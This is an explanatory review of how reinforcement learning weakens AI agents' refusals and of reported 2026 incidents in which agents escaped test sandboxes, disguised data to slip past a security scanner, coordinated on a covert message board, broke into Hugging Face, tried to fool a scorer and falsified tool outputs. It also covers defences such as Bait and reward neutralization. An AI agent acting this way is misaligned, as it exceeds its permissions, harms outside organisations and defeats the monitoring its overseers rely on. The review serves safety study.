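Llama's web agent completed 24 more harmful tasks after training, both because it refused less often and because it became more skilled. Fewer refusals alone would have added about five tasks, and greater skill alone about 14. The remaining five come from the two changes combined. These estimates assume that the tasks it used to refuse were no harder or easier than the rest.

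The last column of the table is only a rough measure of skill. RedCode-Exec also records whether an agent that goes ahead avoids the harmful effect, so some uncompleted tasks may reflect caution. WebDojo detects refusals by matching typical phrases and could miss unusual ones. The web agents also had standing instructions to try not to reject a user's demand, which may partly explain why two of the three models seldom refused even before training.

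A better comparison would test each agent before and after training on harmful tasks and matching harmless versions, and count refusals separately. If the agent improves equally on the harmless versions and on the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse, it has become more skilled. If refusals fall while its score on the harmless versions stays flat, training has made it less likely to refuse without making it more skilled. WebDojo contains 70 harmless tasks modelled on the harmful ones, but the table's figures for ordinary tasks come from other benchmarks. The one used for web tasks is much harder than WebDojo, and the one used for coding consists of household chores in a text game. GLM's score on the chores more than tripled, but it got no better at the harmful coding tasks it attempted.

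This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Refusal training can restore refusals that an agent has lost. But an agent that rarely refused in the first place avoided causing harm mainly because it made mistakes, so any improvement in its skill will make it more likely to complete harmful tasks.

### The first words of an answer

Before training, every refusal by Llama in WebDojo began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals in RedCode-Exec began with "I can't". Hahm and colleagues found that training made words that begin an action much more likely among the first few tokens of Llama's answers to harmful web tasks. This makes sense because the demonstrations always showed an agent carrying out the task.

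The researchers then forced the trained agent to begin each answer with "I can't". It refused every harmful task in WebDojo, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. In coding, it still refused only 11.1% of the harmful tasks.

Their remedy, called PING, searches for a better opening text. GPT-4o proposes five candidates in each of 20 rounds, building on the best ones so far. The researchers test each candidate on a small set of tasks and keep the one with the highest combined score for completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones. On average, this raised the refusal rate by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points.

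Llama's coding agent did worse than the averages suggest, still refusing only 35.6% of the harmful tasks. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, raised this to 39.1%. The paper also gives two different starting points for what appears to be the same Llama web agent. In one table, it completes 61.9% of the harmful tasks and refuses 7.9%, while in another it completes 76.2% and refuses none. Its success on household chores is 71.8% in one table and 84.3% in the other, so the apparent lack of improvement from training may be an error.

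For Llama's web agent, an optimised text produced refusals in 79.4% of cases when placed at the start of the answer, compared with 14.3% at the end of the user's request. The agent's internal activations suggest why. After training, the agent still reacted to harmful phrases such as "hacking tools", but this reaction had faded by the time it began its answer. Strengthening the reaction at that point raised refusals from 0% to 95.9%. Training had apparently left the agent able to recognise harm but weakened the link between recognising it and refusing.

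### Search agents that still refuse

RL on harmless tasks can leave refusals in place and still make an agent's actions more harmful. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used GRPO and an older method, PPO, to train Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on the correct final answer and the proper format.

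They then gave the models harmful requests, and a judge rated the strength of each refusal from 0 to 100. The models refused about as firmly after training as before, with scores of 92.5 and 91.8 for Qwen. A trained Qwen model asked about money laundering would decline and search for its legal consequences instead. The trained Llama model also refused in words, but 57.1% of the time it still sent harmful queries to the web. A test that checks only the written answer would miss these queries.

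The difference became much larger when the researchers made the models search before they could refuse. In one example, the original Qwen model made one safe search and stopped, while the trained one made three harmful searches, each about a different stage of money laundering. The pattern held for both model families and both RL methods. GRPO did more damage on average, possibly because it credits every word of a successful attempt equally, including a query that closely repeats the request.

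The abstract reports that search safety fell by up to 68.6% relative to the original models, but this figure seems to combine the effect of training with the effect of forcing an early search. The original Qwen and Llama models already scored only 36 and 28 out of 100 for search safety when forced to search early, so training worsened an existing weakness. AgentHarm also found that requiring a tool call lowered refusals in most models, without any further training.

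Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose as search safety fell. Yang and colleagues argue that RL rewarded queries that stay close to the user's question, which helps with finding facts but leads to harmful queries when the question is harmful. Greater skill alone doesn't explain the fall in safety well, because the judge rated how harmful each query was, not whether it found anything useful. Lost refusals don't fully explain it either.

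They also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates harmful queries from safe ones, and training moved the models towards its harmful end. Penalizing this movement during training kept search safety at the level of the original models, with little loss of accuracy. That level was already low under forced search, and the penalty did not raise it. They tested only search, so it is unclear whether training with other tools has the same effect.

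### Agents that change themselves

Some agents keep learning after release. They may train on tasks they invent, store notes about past work, write new tools or reorganise the steps they follow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested all four kinds of change.

In one study of self-training, all the models that had learnt by generating their own coding problems and solving them became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. But several of them began as base models without chat or safety training, so the decline isn't clear evidence that self-training destroys a developer's safeguards. A computer-use agent gives better evidence, because it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training and did neither afterwards.

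Refusals can also fall without any change to the model's parameters. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. When the researchers put these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling it to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. A test with equally long but irrelevant notes would help show whether the strategies themselves caused the fall.

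An agent with memory can learn a bad rule from a single success. In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety fell sharply, though the researchers measured this with only ten test requests. In a larger test, they wrote the histories themselves for 40 cases, and several leading models chose the action that had earned good ratings over the user's or company's interests more than 60% of the time. Without the histories, none did. The test shows that past ratings can strongly influence an agent, but because the researchers wrote the histories, it doesn't measure how often such histories arise in practice.

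The effect of changing the agent's working steps has a simpler explanation. Software optimised an agent's procedure for ordinary coding tasks and settled on generating three solutions and combining them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the agent refused each attempt independently at the original rate, it would refuse all three only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), so a procedure that used any solution it got would produce a similar fall. The attempts were probably not fully independent, but Shao and colleagues observed that the combining step favoured more detailed solutions, including harmful ones.

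Agents also wrote or misused insecure tools in 65.5% of the test cases on average. This is a high rate of ordinary carelessness, but without a comparison from before the agents began to change, it isn't evidence that self-improvement made them worse.

### Leaks after harmful actions are filtered out

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested whether developers can make training data safe by removing the harmful parts. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 artificial records of agents at work, which contained tool calls and their results but no written reasoning. The records imitated the attempts an agent makes in RL, but the training was supervised fine-tuning.

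In the first dataset, the agents sometimes harmed others to finish their task, for example by shutting down another agent's program. The second dataset contains the same records after a language model removed these acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each generated another dataset that never contained harmful acts. Dixit used ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use, as a control.

The test placed the trained models in a simulated office where they could leak confidential information. Each model went through the scenario 1,000 times:

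| Training data | Runs with a leak (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Records with harmful acts | 24.9 |
| Same records, harmful acts removed | 24.6 |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5 |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0 |
| ToolACE | 7.3 |

Filtering made practically no difference. More than half of the increase appeared even after training on Gemini's records that had been harmless from the start. Nobody in the scenario asked for a leak, so a weaker tendency to refuse requests doesn't explain the increase. General skill with tools doesn't explain it well either, because all the datasets teach tool use and their effects differ widely.

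Dixit concludes that the instruction to produce harmful behaviour left traces throughout the records, in the choice or order of tools or in their wording. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify the traces. Filtering also changed which tools appeared most often and left records with missing steps, and either could have affected the result. Rewriting the tool names, or removing random steps from the harmless records, would help narrow down the cause.

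In a second scenario, which tested for blackmail, the blackmail rate rose from 0.6% to 1.7% after training on the harmful records and to 2.6% after training on the filtered ones. It didn't rise after training on the harmless datasets. These rates are too low to support firm conclusions. None of the trained models schemed in a separate set of tests.

The leaks also come from a single model and a single prompt. Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a precise rate for that prompt, but a different office scenario could produce a different ranking of the datasets. Scores on general safety benchmarks, which cover things like toxic language and truthfulness, worsened by similar amounts for all the trained models. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the difference between a model that leaked in 7% of runs and one that leaked in 25%.

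## Incidents in developers' own training and test environments

Simulated offices and fake tools keep the harmful actions in an experiment from affecting anyone. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents in training and testing had reached real systems, including some that belonged to other companies, without being told to.

The setting of each incident matters because only training changes the model's parameters. These are the main incidents by setting:

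| Made public in 2026 | Developer of the model | Setting | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Internal use and testing | Got round restrictions to publish a result and to look for private solutions |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Testing | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Testing | Gained access to the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | Anthropic | Testing by UK AISI | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
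| August | OpenAI | Training | Reached the internet and left each other messages in May and June |
| September | OpenAI | Training | Got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot |

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

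In an internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to get out and submit an entry to GitHub. The conflicting instructions may explain why it tried to post there, but neither allowed it to break out of the sandbox.

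Little harm came of this, and other contestants used the model's method in several record entries. In a more worrying episode, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to recover them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was handling so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It stated this purpose openly in its comments to the user.

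Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It has since restored limited access.

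OpenAI attributes these incidents to the model's persistence, the same trait that makes it useful. The company does not name any training environment that taught the model to get around restrictions.

### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI published much more about the training that preceded the Hugging Face breach, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages.

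Four days later, another agent in training lacked a protein database file that its task required. It left a note on the same service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board.

Dead links and a missing file led agents to look for loopholes here, whereas in the vulnerability games researchers had planted the loopholes. OpenAI explains in the technical report that faults in its infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. An agent that stops and reports a broken task may also receive no reward. OpenAI now plans to use more graders that reward agents for stopping and reporting broken tasks.

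OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cyber test in which agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity brought down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

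According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report uses "could" instead of "should".

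### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach happened during testing. In ExploitGym, one of the cyber tests, an agent is given a known flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack that retrieves a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies for customers, to measure the most its models could do.

By 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets as well as the OpenEnv catalogue. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

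Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's staff began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

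Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

METR found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Messages from other agents often led the models to take steps they evidently recognised as off limits. In an example from OpenAI, one agent hesitated over an unauthorised step until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part.

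### Cheating a check that did not exist

The instructions told the agents to use only the flaw named in their task. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without carrying out an attack. But they had read in ExploitGym's published description that the scorer also checks how an agent obtained the flag, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool this check or hide what they had done.

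METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

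OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The company's shorter summary calls this search a primary driver, but also describes agents that continued the attack days after finding the right flag because of concerns about the scorer. The remedy depends on the explanation, because keeping solutions out of reach would stop agents from stealing them but not from investigating a scorer.

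METR based its finding on about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators couldn't read them all in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis. They warn that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. The investigators also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident.

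There is better evidence that impossible tasks played a role. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

METR's report also gives an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be attacked through the intended flaw. If that's right, OpenAI's models must have received credit for some tasks they hadn't solved as intended, which a scorer that checks only the flag would allow.

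### Whether training taught the behaviour

OpenAI connects the breach to training. It reviewed records from runs that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them as training went on. Some of this probing earned reward. In one task, the agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its output with that of a hidden original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine and changed the time.

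OpenAI also thinks training led to the message boards. It trains some models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings where agents had no such tool. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open.

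A broken task could have a large effect, because GRPO gives a rare success a high advantage even if the agent cheated. OpenAI may use a different method, but any method that reinforces high-scoring attempts would also reinforce cheating that scores well.

It's still hard to tell how much training contributed to the breach. A more capable agent finds more weaknesses, so probing could increase during training even if it earned no extra reward. A direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the broken tasks and one without, and run both through ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they trained one copy of a model with a lax grader and another with a strict one. OpenAI's evidence comes from looking back at past runs, and OpenAI says only in its summary that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in the original test.

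The models' tendency to attack surrounding systems also depended on the test conditions. In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the system prompt and software it uses for ChatGPT.

Outsiders have had little chance to test the explanation. OpenAI asked METR to examine events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the incidents in training. The review also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR couldn't run its own tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the broader inquiry that METR wants, which would examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific RL runs and whether the developer's remedies address the causes.

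METR was grateful for the access and called the exercise an excellent precedent. On the forum LessWrong, where the report was also posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter objected that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that American air accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

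### Tests of Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The tests used an outside company's environment, and a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out of their test environment.

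Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs. The rate is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but this is weak evidence of how readily the models would attack a real system, since many of the runs may have offered no way to reach one. The incidents involved three models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. Mistaking a company's systems for part of an exercise is a different fault from recognising them as real and continuing.

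The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in all these tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The incidents show what the models could do under those conditions, but not whether any training environment caused the behaviour.

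### Pauses in training

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned RL run.

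The breach was only one reason for this. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although the pause covered only some of Anthropic's environments.

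ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that after the incidents, Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers, changes to containment and monitoring, and an independent review with METR. The company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

### Isolation and monitoring

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for programs its models write, and separate network controls around those sandboxes. If agents take over one part of the system, the controls are supposed to keep them from reaching the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI has also removed or restricted shared services like the one that became a message board. Previously, agents had no direct internet access but could use a service that did.

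OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the amount varies widely.

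OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

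OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The incident is probably a favourable test of the system, because OpenAI used lessons from it to improve its monitors. An alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and in June they received one and let the test continue.

Monitoring also depends on reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified the output of some tool calls in about 7% of the records it examined, mostly in small experiments. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These accounts conflict unless the monitors use different logs from the ones METR received. However, METR adds that the steps agents took to set up the falsification remained visible.

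In training, OpenAI also rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, and it is building environments that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions. It tested Astra on ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, and a model that learns to avoid one kind of shortcut may still take others.

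### The September pause

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another incident in training. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

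News reports give different reasons for the pause. The Press Trust of India links it to the event of 20 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. As of early October, the pause still appears to be in force.

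In September, OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier RL runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For an RL run, it would have to cover the tasks and graders as well as the sandbox, since the trouble in May began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. When OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, it said new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't publish the evidence that the run met them.

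## Defences tested against harmful reinforcement learning

Sandboxes and monitoring limit what an agent can do while it trains, but they don't stop a grader that rewards harmful actions from changing the model. The available defences depend on who runs the training. A company that sells RL as a service generates the attempts and updates the model, so it can intervene at any point. The developer of an open-weight model can't intervene after release, so it has to build any protection into the parameters beforehand.

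### Planting harmful answers

Bait, the defence that Huang and colleagues propose, is for the service provider, which can't inspect the customer's grader and sees only the rewards it returns. The provider can slip in some answers it knows to be harmful and see how they score.

Before any customer arrives, the provider uses harmful RL to train a separate model, the Bait model, which answers harmful requests. Training for a customer then goes like this:

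1. The customer's environment supplies a task, and the model in training writes a group of answers (24 in the experiments).
2. The provider replaces some of them, six by default, with the Bait model's answers to the same task. It keeps their positions secret.
3. The customer's grader gives every answer in the group a reward.
4. The provider calculates the reward divergence, δ = (mean reward of the planted answers) − (mean reward of the model's own answers).
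5. If δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of all the rewards. If δ is negative, it leaves them alone.
6. The provider computes advantages for the model's own answers and updates the model on those only.

For example, a group of eight answers to a harmful request might include two planted ones. The grader gives the planted answers 9 and 7, and the model's own answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The means are 8 and 1, so the difference, δ, is 7 and the provider reverses the rewards. This changes the advantage of the model's own most harmful answer from 1.73 to −1.73 and that of each of the three refusals from −0.87 to 0.87, so the customer's attempt to train the model toward harm trains it to refuse instead.

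At each step of the published algorithm, the provider tosses a coin to decide whether to plant any answers. The formula is undefined for a group with no planted answers, so it is unclear how the provider treats such a group.

Huang and colleagues tested Bait in their own simulation, where one task in five was harmful. The table gives the results for three kinds of harmless task, with the variation over three runs:

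| Harmless tasks | Harmful score without Bait | Harmful score with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 91.9 | 95.7 |
| Household simulation | 59.4 ± 5.4 | 14.5 ± 11.5 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| WebShop | 61.1 ± 1.4 | 22.0 ± 14.0 | 62.0 | 61.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 14.5 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

In the card game, the model with the defence ended with almost the same harmful score as before training and learnt the game at least as well as without the defence. The other two results are less consistent. If the variation is a standard deviation, at least one of the three WebShop runs ended with a harmful score of 30 or more.

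A real provider wouldn't know which harmful questions or which grader an attacker would use. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the Bait model with a different grader and different questions from those in the simulated attack. When they took the attack questions from two other datasets, the harmful score still ended below 7.

Each training step took 3.8% longer with Bait, mostly because the Bait model had to write its answers. Memory use rose by 46.7%, from 99 to 145 gigabytes per processor, because the Bait model stayed loaded throughout. Another drawback is that the provider sends harmful answers, written by a model it trained for that purpose, to every customer who submits harmful questions, and the customer can read and keep them.

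### False alarms

Early in training, Bait wrongly flagged up to 75% of the groups of harmless tasks. The model could hardly play the card game yet, so all its answers scored zero, as did the planted answers. This made δ zero, which counts as an alarm. Huang and colleagues point out that these false alarms do no damage, because reversing scores that are all zero changes nothing.

The explanation holds for tasks that the model can't do at first, but many customers will start with tasks that it can already do half the time, because the model learns most from those. A Bait model made from a similar starting point might also solve about half of them, because harmful RL leaves most abilities intact. With six planted answers, 18 of the model's own and a 50% success rate for both, δ would be zero or higher about 55% of the time. The provider would then reverse the rewards in more than half of the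 groups it checks, and a customer with a harmless environment would get very little training for their money. The problem would fade once the model solved more tasks than the Bait model, but the reversed rewards might make it hard to get that far.

A provider could avoid this by collecting δ over many groups, instead of reversing the rewards group by group, and having someone look at the customer's environment if the planted answers keep winning. This would lose the automatic correction, but honest customers would not have their training silently reversed.

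### What the error bound guarantees

Huang and colleagues also give an upper limit on how often Bait misses a harmful grader. Suppose such a grader gives rewards between 0 and C, and planted answers score b points more on average than the model's own. Bait misses the grader if δ is negative by chance. This requires the mean score of the planted answers to fall at least b/2 below its expected value, or the mean score of the model's own answers to rise at least b/2 above its own.

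Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers within a fixed range, limits the probability of each event. With e planted answers in a group of G, the limits are exp(−e b² / (2C²)) and exp(−(G − e) b² / (2C²)). Adding the two, and using the larger one for both, gives

P(miss) ≤ 2 exp(−min(e, G − e) b² / (2C²))

In the experiments, G was 24 and e was 6. For a reward scale of 0 to 10 and an illustrative gap of b = 6, the exponent is −6 × 36 / 200 = −1.08, and the limit is 2 × 0.34 = 0.68. Under the theorem, Bait would therefore miss a harmful grader in at most 68% of groups, and the measured rate was about 5%.

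Even with a gap of 10, where every planted answer scored 10 and every other answer 0, the limit would be 10%, twice the measured rate. To guarantee 5% with a gap of 6, the provider would need at least 21 planted answers and 21 of the model's own in each group. With a single planted answer the limit is 1.67, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. In practice, though, one planted answer was enough to keep the harmful score at 6.1.

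The limit is so loose because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which rewards jump between 0 and 10. In practice, planted answers mostly scored between 6 and 10 and the model's own between 0 and 2, so the two averages rarely came near each other. The case for Bait therefore depends on the measurements rather than the theorem.

The check also works only while the model in training is less harmful than the Bait model. Once the two are equally harmful, b is zero and the planted answers provide no signal. A provider therefore has to apply the check from the first step of training, while the model still refuses. The theorem also gives no limit on false alarms.

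### A customer who knows the method

An attacker who has read about Bait could try to recognise the planted answers and give them low rewards. Huang and colleagues simulated this attack, which at its most effective raised the miss rate from about 5% to about 30%. The model still ended with a low harmful score of 6.2 with six planted answers.

The attacker can distinguish the planted answers only by their harmfulness, so any rule that marks them down also marks down the model's own harmful answers, which the attacker wants to strengthen. Even with Bait's detection switched off, the more aggressively the attack cut the rewards, the less harm it taught the model. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, an attacker who mixes random rewards into the harmful ones would face a similar trade-off, because the randomness that makes the preference for harmful answers harder for the provider to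 detect also makes it harder for the model to learn.

The adaptive attacker did better when only one answer was planted, raising the harmful score to 13.7. A provider that plants fewer answers to save computing therefore gives up some protection, mainly against attackers who know the method.

This is only one adaptive attack, tried by the people who designed the defence. Huang and colleagues leave others to future work.

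### Whether Bait can recognise a dual-use environment

Bait responds to rewards, so it works the same way whether a customer favours harmful answers deliberately or by mistake, and it covers the deliberate route to harm and part of the accidental one. But the planted answers have to contain the fault that the grader favours. In the invented shop where lies increased sales, a planted answer would have to be a lie about the product. A Bait model trained on questions about crime and violence might write an honest sales pitch instead, so the provider would not detect the problem.

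Bait also would not help when ordinary training on harmless tasks weakens a model's refusals. The grader in such an environment does not score harmful actions higher, so there is nothing for Bait to detect.

Dual-use environments are harder still, and Huang and colleagues didn't test one. For example, an environment might give an agent a reward of 1 for each confirmed flaw it finds in a program. Say the Bait model never refuses and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, while the model in training has the same skill but refuses half the time, so it succeeds in only 10%. On average δ is then 0.1, and Bait will tend to raise an alarm. If the model in training never refuses and improves to 40%, δ averages −0.2 and Bait will tend not to raise an alarm.

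Neither result depends on what the customer wants. A security team and a criminal group could submit this same environment, and δ would be the same for both because the tasks, answers and rewards would be identical. With the first result, Bait would tend to penalise both customers, and with the second it would let both through. The second is probably more common in practice, given that gpt-oss-120b never refused the cyber tests in OpenAI's worst-case training. No other statistic calculated only from the answers and rewards could distinguish the two customers either.

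Bait could perhaps help where a defender's grader and an attacker's grader differ. A defender might reward an agent for finding and repairing a flaw, while an attacker might give extra reward for avoiding detection or causing damage. The provider could then plant pairs of attempts that find the same flaw but differ in the harmful part, and compare their rewards. But these attempts would involve tool calls as well as text, so if the customer's environment were connected to real systems, the provider itself would be carrying out harmful actions. Nobody has tested this version, and an attacker could defeat it by rewarding only the skill and leaving the harmful use for later.

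### Leaving nothing to reward

When attackers run the training on their own machines, the defender can't see or change any rewards. It can try to ensure that the attacker's grader finds no differences between answers. A team at Baidu and several universities, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give a formula for how often such differences arise. If each answer is safe with probability p, a group of G independent answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

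P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, 97% of groups of 16 answers will contain both compliant answers and refusals, and harmful RL can strengthen the compliant answers in each of those groups. If the model complies only once in 1,000 answers, 1.6% of groups are mixed.

In practice, graders also score some refusals higher than others. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to break into a WiFi network. The original model refuses and gets a harmful score of 0 out of 10. After ten steps of harmful RL, it takes a first step towards compliance by adding some tips to its refusal, which the attacker's grader scores at 2. By step 20 it complies and scores 9.

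In Cao's defence, called reward neutralization, the developer trains the model with GRPO before release and gives the highest reward to refusals that contain as little information as possible. Explanation or advice lowers the reward, even within a refusal. The model then answers harmful requests with short, similar refusals, so the attacker's grader has little basis for scoring one above another.

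Cao tested this defence on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 60 to 80 training prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The attacks used 20 new prompts per subject and ran for 200 steps. The defended models' harmfulness scores stayed at 2 or below, while ordinary models' scores reached 7 to 9 within 50 steps.

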